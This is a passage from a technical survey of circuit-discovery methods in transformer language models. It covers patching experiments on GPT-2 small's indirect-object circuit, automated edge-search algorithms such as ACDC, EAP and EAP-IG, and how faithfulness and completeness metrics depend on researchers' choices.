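| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n,$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, and reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John". When both are reversed, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, so attention and output again agree.

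The position signal seems to be relative. When Wang and colleagues used sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 originally. These interventions were global, so they show what information the S-inhibition heads send, but not that all of it travels along the edges into the name movers' queries.

A test on new sentences supports the general account that the model avoids whichever name is repeated. If it does, repeating "Mary" as well should reduce the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave "John" the higher logit on 23% of prompts. When the added sentence was about John instead, the difference was 3.64.

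### Edges further upstream

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They send information about the first "John"'s position without attending to that token, so earlier heads must have already brought the information to the second "John". It then enters the S-inhibition heads through their values. This kind of edge doesn't affect the S-inhibition heads' own attention, so Wang and colleagues relied on the logit difference.

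Wang and colleagues found four senders: two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs carrying an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. The four heads therefore supply the position signal but little of the name signal, which may come from the second "John" itself.

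One step earlier in the circuit, patching into the induction heads' keys identified two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2. Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. This is evidence for the standard edge into the key and against the alternative, in which an earlier head passes a position through the query. Unusually, the induction heads in this circuit pass later heads information about where "John" occurred instead of supplying the next token. The effect must also pass through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers to reach the logits, so the output measure tests a whole chain of edges.

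### Negative and backup name movers

The direct-path test also identified the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. These heads scored 98% on the copying test with the sign of their output reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong.

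Wang and colleagues kept only the proposed circuit in the model and removed head 11.10 from it. Removing head 10.7 as well raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. An edge that directs a negative name mover towards "Mary" therefore makes "Mary" less likely, although the attention pattern looks like that of an ordinary name mover. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the same division between heads on another task, in which a false statement in the prompt competes with a fact the model has learned. All five heads it describes attend to the same token, but 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favour the statement, while 10.7 and 11.10 favour the fact.

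The second complication appeared when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues call eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. Four of these resemble the name movers, while the others attend to both names equally or favour "John".

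Misdirecting a name mover can do more damage than removing it, so the edges into the name movers may matter even though removing these heads causes only a 5% drop. Removal takes away a head's support for "Mary", but a patched query can also make the head copy "John". The rest of the model then has to offset both the lost support for "Mary" and the new support for "John".

### Candidate edges from singular vectors

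Path patching needs a counterfactual prompt and many runs of the model. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for edges in a single normal run instead. Their method starts from the receiver's query-key matrix $M$, which a singular value decomposition splits into 64 terms:

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Leaving bias terms and normalisation aside, the attention score is then

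$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ in the query position's residual stream with a direction $v_k$ in the key position's. It contributes a lot only if both residual streams have large components along their respective directions.

Franco and Crovella found that a few large positive terms usually account for the whole score of a strongly attended token, while the rest cancel out. To separate the two groups, they discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms were 9, 4, 1, −2 and −3, the last four would add to zero, and the method would keep only the 9. It typically keeps 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses a single term, while the duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because it has to compare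 whole tokens.

The next step is to measure how much each earlier head wrote in the selected directions. If a sender wrote $\Delta(i)$ at the query position, and $S$ is the set of selected terms, its contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k\in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k\cdot\Delta(i).$$

For the key position, $v_k$ and $\Delta(j)$ replace $u_k$ and $\Delta(i)$. The method keeps the smallest group of senders that together supply at least 70% of the total, then repeats the process for those senders. It follows a head only if more than half of the head's attention is on one token, and it ignores attention to the first token of the text.

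*Talking Heads* (2024) independently used singular vectors to predict known connections in GPT-2 from its weights. Franco and Crovella select different directions for each prompt, so their edges depend on the input.

They traced 256 indirect object prompts, starting from the three name movers. Selecting directions was essential, because when they used all 64 terms, many unrelated heads seemed to feed the name movers. With only the selected terms, the S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out, as did heads 7.3 and 7.9 for one name mover. The most frequent edges connected 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 published circuit heads that the trace could have reached.

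The trace also found edges into the name movers' keys at "Mary", which Wang and colleagues had not tested. But the trace, like QK attributions, only divides an existing attention score, so its edges still needed testing by intervention.

### Removing and boosting a small signal

To test the edges, Franco and Crovella changed only the part of the sender's output that lies in the selected directions. Ablating an edge subtracts this signal, and boosting it adds the signal a second time. They used both local and global interventions. As a control, they made similar changes using the same number of directions, chosen at random from those the method had not selected. They mainly measured the change in logit difference.

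For almost all the tested edges, ablation lowered the logit difference and boosting raised it, as expected. Edges with larger traced contributions generally had larger effects. Local interventions changed the residual stream very little, with a cosine similarity between before and after generally above 0.999, so the effects are unlikely to come from pushing the model into a grossly unnatural state. Getting opposite effects from removing and adding the same signal is also better evidence than damage alone, because almost any disturbance can do damage.

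The ablations also lowered the receiver's attention score in every example Franco and Crovella show. For local ablations, this is weak evidence, because the method selects signals that add to the score, so subtracting one should lower it almost by definition. The output result is more informative because the selection doesn't use the output.

For local ablations of edges into 10.0's key, the logit difference fell in proportion to the fall in the attention score. For global ablations it generally didn't, since other components read the signal too. Even the local ablations may not isolate the key's effect. As Franco and Crovella describe the intervention, it changes the receiver's whole input at that position, so an ablation aimed at the key at "Mary" would also slightly change the value there.

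Franco and Crovella ablated several edges at once by removing the outgoing signals of two first-layer heads, 0.9 and 0.11, which feed parallel paths. Global ablation had a considerable effect for each head alone and a larger effect for both together. Local ablations had less effect, which Franco and Crovella attribute to redundant paths.

### The edges into head 9.6

Head 9.6 was the exception. When Franco and Crovella locally ablated the edges into its query at the end of the prompt, its attention score fell as expected, but the model's preference for the correct name grew. (They describe this as a rise in the correct name's logit, but their plots show the logit difference.) Boosting the same edges weakened the preference. Local ablations that lowered the attention score more also improved the output more. Ablating the same signals globally made the output worse.

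| Readout after ablation | Result | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score of 9.6 | Falls | The edges help the model find the answer |
| Logit difference, local ablation | Rises | The edges work against the answer |
| Logit difference, global ablation | Falls | The signals help the model find the answer |

An attention-only test would have suggested that these edges support the correct prediction by directing a name mover to the correct name. They may direct it there, but for this receiver they don't support the correct prediction. A global ablation would have seemed to confirm the mistake, because it also cuts off the signals to other components that use them to produce the right answer. Only the local output measure shows that the model does better when head 9.6 doesn't receive the signals but the other components still do.

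Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers, but leave the question open. Wang and colleagues found that its direct effect supports the correct name, so it isn't simply another negative name mover. Later heads may overcompensate for the change. If 9.6 writes less in favour of "Mary", for example, the negative name movers might reduce their suppression of that name by even more.

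The attention score may also be misleading, because changing the query changes the scores of all positions. If the score for "John" fell more than the score for "Mary", the attention weight on "Mary" could have risen. Recording head 9.6's attention weights and direct contribution after the ablation would distinguish these explanations.

An older result slightly supports overcompensation. In the version of the model that kept only the proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers one after another. Removing 9.9 and then 10.0 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 1.91, but removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. Here they replaced the head's whole output, so a misleading attention score can't explain the rise. But the other two name movers were already missing, so 9.6 may not have the same effect in the intact model.

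This exception doesn't contradict their edge test, which patched the queries of the name movers together. If the edges into 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference enough, patching all three edges together lowers it even if the edge into 9.6 has the opposite effect. Testing each receiver separately would reveal the difference.

### Later versions of the method

The 2024 method has a weakness: it explains the score of a single position, although attention weights depend only on differences between scores. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, address this with a measure they call relative attention. For a head that can attend to $n$ positions, it is

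$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l\neq j} s_{il},$$

the score of one position minus the average score of the others. Because this is still a sum of contributions, the method can divide it among directions and senders as before.

A poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that the method consistently selected few directions. The method produced a circuit for each prompt without counterfactuals, and these circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits from other methods did. Changing the selected signals affected the model's performance even though the changes barely altered the residual stream. The method also found signals that make heads attend to the first token by default.

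Relative attention is still an imperfect substitute for the attention weight. If the scaled scores are 10 for "Mary", 14 for "John" and 0 for each of eight other positions, the relative attention to "Mary" is high, at 8.4. But the attention weight on "Mary" is only 0.018, because "John" receives nearly all of the attention.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use the attention weight itself to find circuits. They estimate how much each sender contributes to the weight through each direction, then remove the largest contributions until the weight falls below a threshold, which for indirect object prompts is 2.5 times the weight under uniform attention. Most of the resulting signals use a single direction. The circuits have fewer edges than those of the 2025 method but agree about equally well with the published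 circuits. Ablating or boosting the signals affected performance more than ablating or boosting random signals.

Franco and colleagues used the newer method to show that one head can use different signals on prompts that seem to pose the same task. They compared prompts in which the correct name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John", with prompts in which it comes second, as in "John and Mary … John". GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups by this order. Head 9.9 moved the correct name in both groups, but the signals entering its query in one group's most typical circuit pointed in a partly opposite direction to those in the other's.

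When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends to the marked name. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. An automated system produced these descriptions by using a language model to label the signals. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on the labels.

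If the description is right, the keys matter more than Wang and colleagues assumed. At the first mention of "Mary", the model has no information about which name will be repeated, but it can already encode that "Mary" is the second name in the pair. A later query can then use that information once "John" has appeared again.

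## From single edges to whole circuits

Testing one edge properly takes a counterfactual prompt, several runs of the model and a readout that suits the claim. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the graph that automated methods commonly use, where the nodes are heads and MLPs. Researchers therefore use an algorithm to search the graph and an output measure to judge each edge. The algorithm returns a set of edges, often several hundred, and researchers need a separate test to find out whether they work together as a circuit.

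### Pruning edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues built such an algorithm, called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It begins with every edge in place and works back from the logits to the embeddings.

1. Run the model on counterfactual prompts and store what every edge carries.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the stored value.
3. Measure how far the prediction now lies from the full model's. If the KL divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
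4. After testing every edge into this node, move to the next node back.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge, the condition for removal is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

ACDC tests each edge after it has already removed other edges, so the result can differ from path patching in the intact model. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove the first without affecting the output, but then has to keep the second.

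The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. On the Python documentation task, with a threshold of 0.095, ACDC cut a four-layer model from 1,377 edges to 34. The final KL divergence was 1.2 because many small increases had added up.

ACDC's best-known result is on the larger-number task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"). Using probability difference instead of KL as the readout, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the handmade circuit. That circuit has 262 edges in the ACDC paper's encoding, so the run recovered at most about a quarter of them.

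On the indirect object task, a run with KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 gave 443 edges. These included edges of the negative name movers, but also edges of several heads outside the published circuit.

The choice of replacement value matters as much as the threshold. The table shows how well ACDC's edges matched known circuits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance level.

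| Task | Counterfactual values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Larger number | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Compiled model, proportions | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled model, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The last two models are tiny transformers that researchers compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known exactly. Zeros worked perfectly on these models but poorly on GPT-2, so neither replacement is a safe default. The order of testing can also matter. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest, although head numbers are arbitrary.

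### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a first-order estimate. Let $z_u$ be what sender $u$ writes on the original prompt, $z'_u$ what it writes on the counterfactual, and $L$ the readout. For a small change in what the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries,

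$$L_{\text{patched}} - L \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u}\bigg|_{\text{via } v}.$$

The derivative counts only the influence that passes through receiver $v$. Since $v$'s input is a sum of everything written before it, this derivative is the same for every edge into that input. It equals $\nabla_v L$, the gradient with respect to the input itself. The score of the edge is therefore

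$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L.$$

One run on each prompt gives all the activation changes, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge in the model using roughly as much compute as three runs. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on the Python documentation task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. EAP's estimate for any particular edge may therefore be unreliable, even though the method is good at finding published edges. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP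 to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results on this task.

The estimate fails when the readout doesn't change linearly between the two prompts. For one edge that EAP badly overestimated, Syed and colleagues found that the curve rose steeply at first and then flattened. EAP can also underestimate an important edge, giving it a score near zero, if the curve is flat at the original prompt and falls steeply later.

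First-order estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. If a single edge accounts for the whole score gap of 12 between two positions, removing that edge lowers the attention weight by about 0.5. The first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.00007, because the slope is almost zero at that gap.

EAP also can't use KL divergence. Before any intervention the KL is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

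### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced both problems with integrated gradients, a technique from research on which input words matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, computes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages the results:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

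Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. At the blended embeddings, the prediction differs from the original, so KL has a usable gradient.

In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced gaps from 2.4 to 12 gives an estimated fall of 0.20. With 100 steps the estimate is 0.485, close to the true fall of 0.5. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice, but a case as extreme as this one would need more. The blends also don't correspond to any real text, so some of the gradients are taken in states the model would never normally enter.

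On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits, and often better. Circuits based on exact patching of each edge sometimes did better than both. Hanna and colleagues selected edges by absolute score to keep those that work against the answer as well as those that support it.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* identifies a remaining fault in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the prompts. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step.

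In a small example, integrated gradients rank two edges in the wrong order and CEAP ranks them correctly. Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the counterfactual to 1 at the original. The first edge carries $\alpha^2$ and adds the square of that value to the readout, so its true effect is 1. The second carries $\alpha$ and adds 0.8 times that value, so its true effect is 0.8. Integrated gradients score them at 0.67 and 0.8, while CEAP scores them at 1 and 0.8. The study proves that CEAP always preserves the order when contributions are only added together. A real transformer also combines them in other ways, so the proof doesn't cover every edge.

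### Scores from a normal run

Other methods avoid counterfactual prompts when building the graph and use interventions only to check it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced UNPACK, which reads the strength of connections from a single ordinary run. For a sender feeding a head's key, the interaction score is the standard deviation, over the positions $j$ that the head can attend to, of

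$$\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K \Delta_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

A sender that adds the same amount to every position's attention score gets an edge score of zero, because a uniform shift doesn't change the attention pattern. For an MLP, the edge score is the length of the vector that the sender adds to the MLP's inputs.

To check these scores, the researchers added up each component's scores over all later heads, or over all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs to those heads or MLPs and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary text. They did this in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the summed score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs.

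This is good evidence that the total score predicts how much a component's communication matters. It doesn't validate the score of any single edge, because each ablation cut the connections to all later heads or all later MLPs together.

UNPACK can also trace connections back from a chosen head. On indirect object prompts, it ranked an S-inhibition head first among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but typically only tenth among the inputs to their keys. It also recovered the published connections into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys. These rankings exclude the first layer, whose components got high credit even on prompts without a repeated name, while credit for the published heads fell sharply on those prompts. A large contribution can therefore be something like a constant offset, present regardless of whether a name repeats. Detecting this required the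 counterfactual prompts that the method otherwise avoids.

A check can also measure the effect on the receiver. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built graphs for conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The nodes are features from a sparse autoencoder, and most of the comparison concerned features that describe a whole conversation turn. An edge weight is a gradient-based estimate of how much one feature's activation affects another feature's input.

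Der and colleagues added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of a turn and measured the change in the receiving feature's input. In 36,000 interventions, the direction of the effect almost always matched the sign of the edge weight. The size of the effect matched the size of the weight less closely, and the match weakened as conversations got longer. A perfect match in size was unlikely because the edge weight includes the source's activation, while the intervention always added the same amount.

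The test covered only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it couldn't detect important edges the method had missed. Like an attention-level measure, it showed whether the receiver responded, but not whether that response affected the model's answer.

### Faithfulness

Scores for individual edges can't establish that a set of edges is enough to produce a behaviour. Two edges may do the same job, cancel each other or matter only in combination. The usual test keeps the selected edges and replaces all the others at once. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the input to receiver $v$ is

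$$\sum_u \big[i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Here $z_u$ is what the sender writes during this run, when its own inputs have already lost their other edges. An omission near the start of the circuit therefore affects everything after it.

The normalised faithfulness rescales the circuit's readout in the same way as researchers rescale the logit difference after a patch:

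$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's score, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts. If $b$ is 3.5 and $b'$ is 0, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 is 80% faithful. Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the answer.

Researchers had mostly judged search methods by their overlap with handmade circuits. Hanna and colleagues argued that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness, because EAP and EAP-IG can overlap about equally with a published circuit and still differ in whether their edges reproduce the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' results support the same conclusion on the Python documentation task, where a positive logit difference means that the model prefers the correct variable name.

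| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Handmade | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the handmade one, and both rank a wrong name above the correct one. So the high score on this task, 0.982, measured agreement with a circuit that doesn't do the task. The researchers who proposed the handmade edges didn't have the software to test them.

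The 258-edge circuit has a slightly higher logit difference than the full model, but its KL of 0.33 shows that their predictions still differ. *Circuit Condensation* reports KL alongside accuracy for this reason. It retrains part of a model while removing edges, to concentrate a behaviour in fewer of them. The method trains the model to match the original's whole output distribution, because training on the correct answers could let it relearn the task through the remaining edges. The resulting circuits had a median KL of 0.215, and were smaller than EAP-IG's at comparable accuracy in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model. However, they are circuits of a retrained model and may not describe how the original one worked.

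KL can also be turned into a normalised score. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, divides the circuit's KL by the KL with every edge replaced and subtracts the result from one, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' "proportion explained". This score can't exceed 1, whereas one based on logit difference can if the circuit does the task better than the full model.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues asked more of their indirect object circuit than faithfulness. Write $F(X)$ for the average logit difference when only the heads in $X$ keep working, $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit. Their criteria are:

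- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(M\setminus K) - F(C\setminus K)|$ is small. The circuit and the model should still behave alike after both lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a subset $K$ such that removing $v$ makes a large difference once the heads in $K$ are gone.

The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, coming within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of the circuit had 1,041 edges and retained 79% of the logit difference (3.24 of 4.11), with a KL divergence of 0.44.

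Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets they found by searching for ones that made the circuit fail. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, but it behaved very differently from the model on some subsets from the search. For minimality, they found a suitable $K$ for every head, although some of the changes were small. The earlier comparison of the two negative name movers is one of these minimality tests, with 11.10 as $K$ and 10.7 as $v$.

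Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' majority-vote example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose five identical components each vote for A on the original prompt and B on the counterfactual, and the model outputs whichever gets more votes. The proposed circuit contains three of them.

| | Votes for A | Output | Votes for A after removing one circuit component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | A | 4 | A |
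| Circuit | 3 | A | 2 | B |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, and it needs all three of its components. But it leaves out two others that the model uses in exactly the same way. It is also incomplete, because removing one component breaks the circuit but not the full model. Ten different sets of three would work equally well. ACDC would remove the first two components it tested and keep the other three, so the circuit it reported would depend on the order of testing. Testing each component alone in the full model would show no effect.

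Under Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality, all five components can be included in the circuit, because each becomes necessary once two others are removed. Researchers who define a minimal circuit as the smallest faithful one would include only three. Which definition is better depends on whether the aim is to describe everything the model uses or to find a set of components sufficient to reproduce its behaviour.

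Conmy and colleagues built a similar case, an OR gate that computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero. When $x$ and $y$ are both 1, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. ACDC found one of the two inputs, and a gradient method found neither because the gradient is zero at that point. Integrated gradients should do better. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

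Testing each part of the finished circuit has the opposite weakness, because it can make unnecessary parts look necessary. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the example of a network that combines three components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If the components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing only one copy makes the result wrong, so each copy seems necessary, even though removing both still gives $x_2$.

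Only testing subsets can rule this out, and most circuits have too many subsets to test. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, while a 400-edge circuit has $2^{400}$. *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset for 19 of its small circuits. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset, and the other eight contained edges that could be removed without making the circuit unfaithful.

### How the score depends on the test

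Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores changed a lot with apparently minor details of the ablation. They concluded that a score depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. Later work has found several more ways that researchers' choices affect the score.

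The choice of counterfactual affects a circuit's faithfulness score even if the circuit's output stays the same. On the indirect object task, Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Others swap the two names, which roughly reverses the logit difference. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the original prompt, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.75 is 50% faithful with the first counterfactual and 75% faithful with the second.

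The result of a circuit test also depends on which edges the test keeps. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such tests overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with tests that kept only the selected edges, so a claim about particular edges needs the stricter test.

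The required level of faithfulness can change conclusions about circuit size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two versions of GPT-2 small, one normally and one to resist small disturbances of its embeddings. The table shows how many edges each version needed on the indirect object task, with edges ranked by EAP-IG.

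| Faithfulness | Normal training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the normally trained model, raising faithfulness from 85% to 95% expanded the circuit from 3% of all edges to about half. Whether the model does this task with a small circuit therefore depends on which level of faithfulness is required. Elimadi used swapped names as the counterfactual, so if the swap exactly reversed the logit difference, a circuit with 85% faithfulness would keep only 70% of the original difference.

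*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates circuits across a range of sizes rather than at a single size. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. A private test set prevents researchers from tuning their methods to the final evaluation. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG has the best average result among the methods MIB compares. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

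However, an area has its own bias: it is higher when small, incomplete circuits perform well, which may not be what a researcher wants to know about. In Elimadi's experiment, the area was 0.87 for the normally trained model and 0.60 for the robust one, although the robust model had a much smaller circuit at 90% and 95%.

Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces the most extreme values to the denominator of the faithfulness score. If the readout differs between the original and counterfactual prompts by 0.02 in the full model and by 0.08 in the circuit, the circuit scores 400%, even though the error is only 0.06. Such prompts provide little evidence about the circuit, and reporting the unnormalised difference next to the percentage makes them easy to spot.

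All these scores measure the prediction of one token or a few. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG with a divergence such as KL to find heads that appear in the circuits of reasoning models but not in the circuits of the models they came from. They then set 5 to 10 of these heads to zero while the models solved whole problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, but a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads from a trivia circuit also raised the larger model's score, to 50.0%. These are changes of one, four and three problems out of 30. These results give little support to the claim that the selected heads are specifically responsible for reasoning.

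### Different circuits for one behaviour

If two searches return different edges, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the searches may have found different descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a form of induction, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. In five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC separately on common and rare tokens and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

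Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, however, the edges that seemed specific to one kind also helped on the others. Edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also returned different circuits. Most likely, the model has many interchangeable edges, as in the majority vote, and small differences in the prompts affect which of them ACDC removes first.

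The researchers also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result more convincing, but it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or within a component, which their circuits couldn't represent.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes, by contrast, that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and that there may be no circuit that covers every phrasing of a task. When GPT-2 small was tested on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

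Low overlap alone wouldn't establish this, given how Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits behaved. The sharp division by template is harder to explain as noise in the search, and Franco and colleagues found a similar division on the indirect object task, where the signals entering the same head also differed. The two results are compatible, because the mechanism may stay the same when the words change but not when the sentence structure does. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is the way to find out whether a particular pair shares a mechanism.

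Even a circuit that passes on every prompt in a test set might fail with slightly different replacement values. Hadad and colleagues therefore replaced the finite sample with a proof. They require that

$$\big\lVert f_C(x \mid a) - f_G(x)\big\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A},$$

where $f_G(x)$ is the full model's output, $f_C(x \mid a)$ the circuit's output when the parts outside it have the values $a$, and $\delta$ the permitted error. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every combination of values that those parts can take over a continuous range of inputs. A verification program then either proves the bound or fails to. In their experiments, even tiny changes could break circuits that had passed tests on sampled values. The proof covers only the chosen range and tolerance, and they applied it to vision models, so it remains to be shown that the approach can handle a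 language model with tens of thousands of edges.

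## Controls that an edge test needs

Suppose a researcher patches the edge from the previous-token head into the induction head's key, and "ley" becomes less likely after the second "Durs". The researcher may still be wrong to conclude that the model uses this edge to predict "ley". Each of four possible problems needs its own control. The code may have changed something other than that edge. Any disturbance of similar size might have lowered the probability as much. The patch may have put the model in a state that no text produces. Or the researcher may have tried hundreds of edges and reported the one that looked best on these prompts.

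### Checking what the code changes

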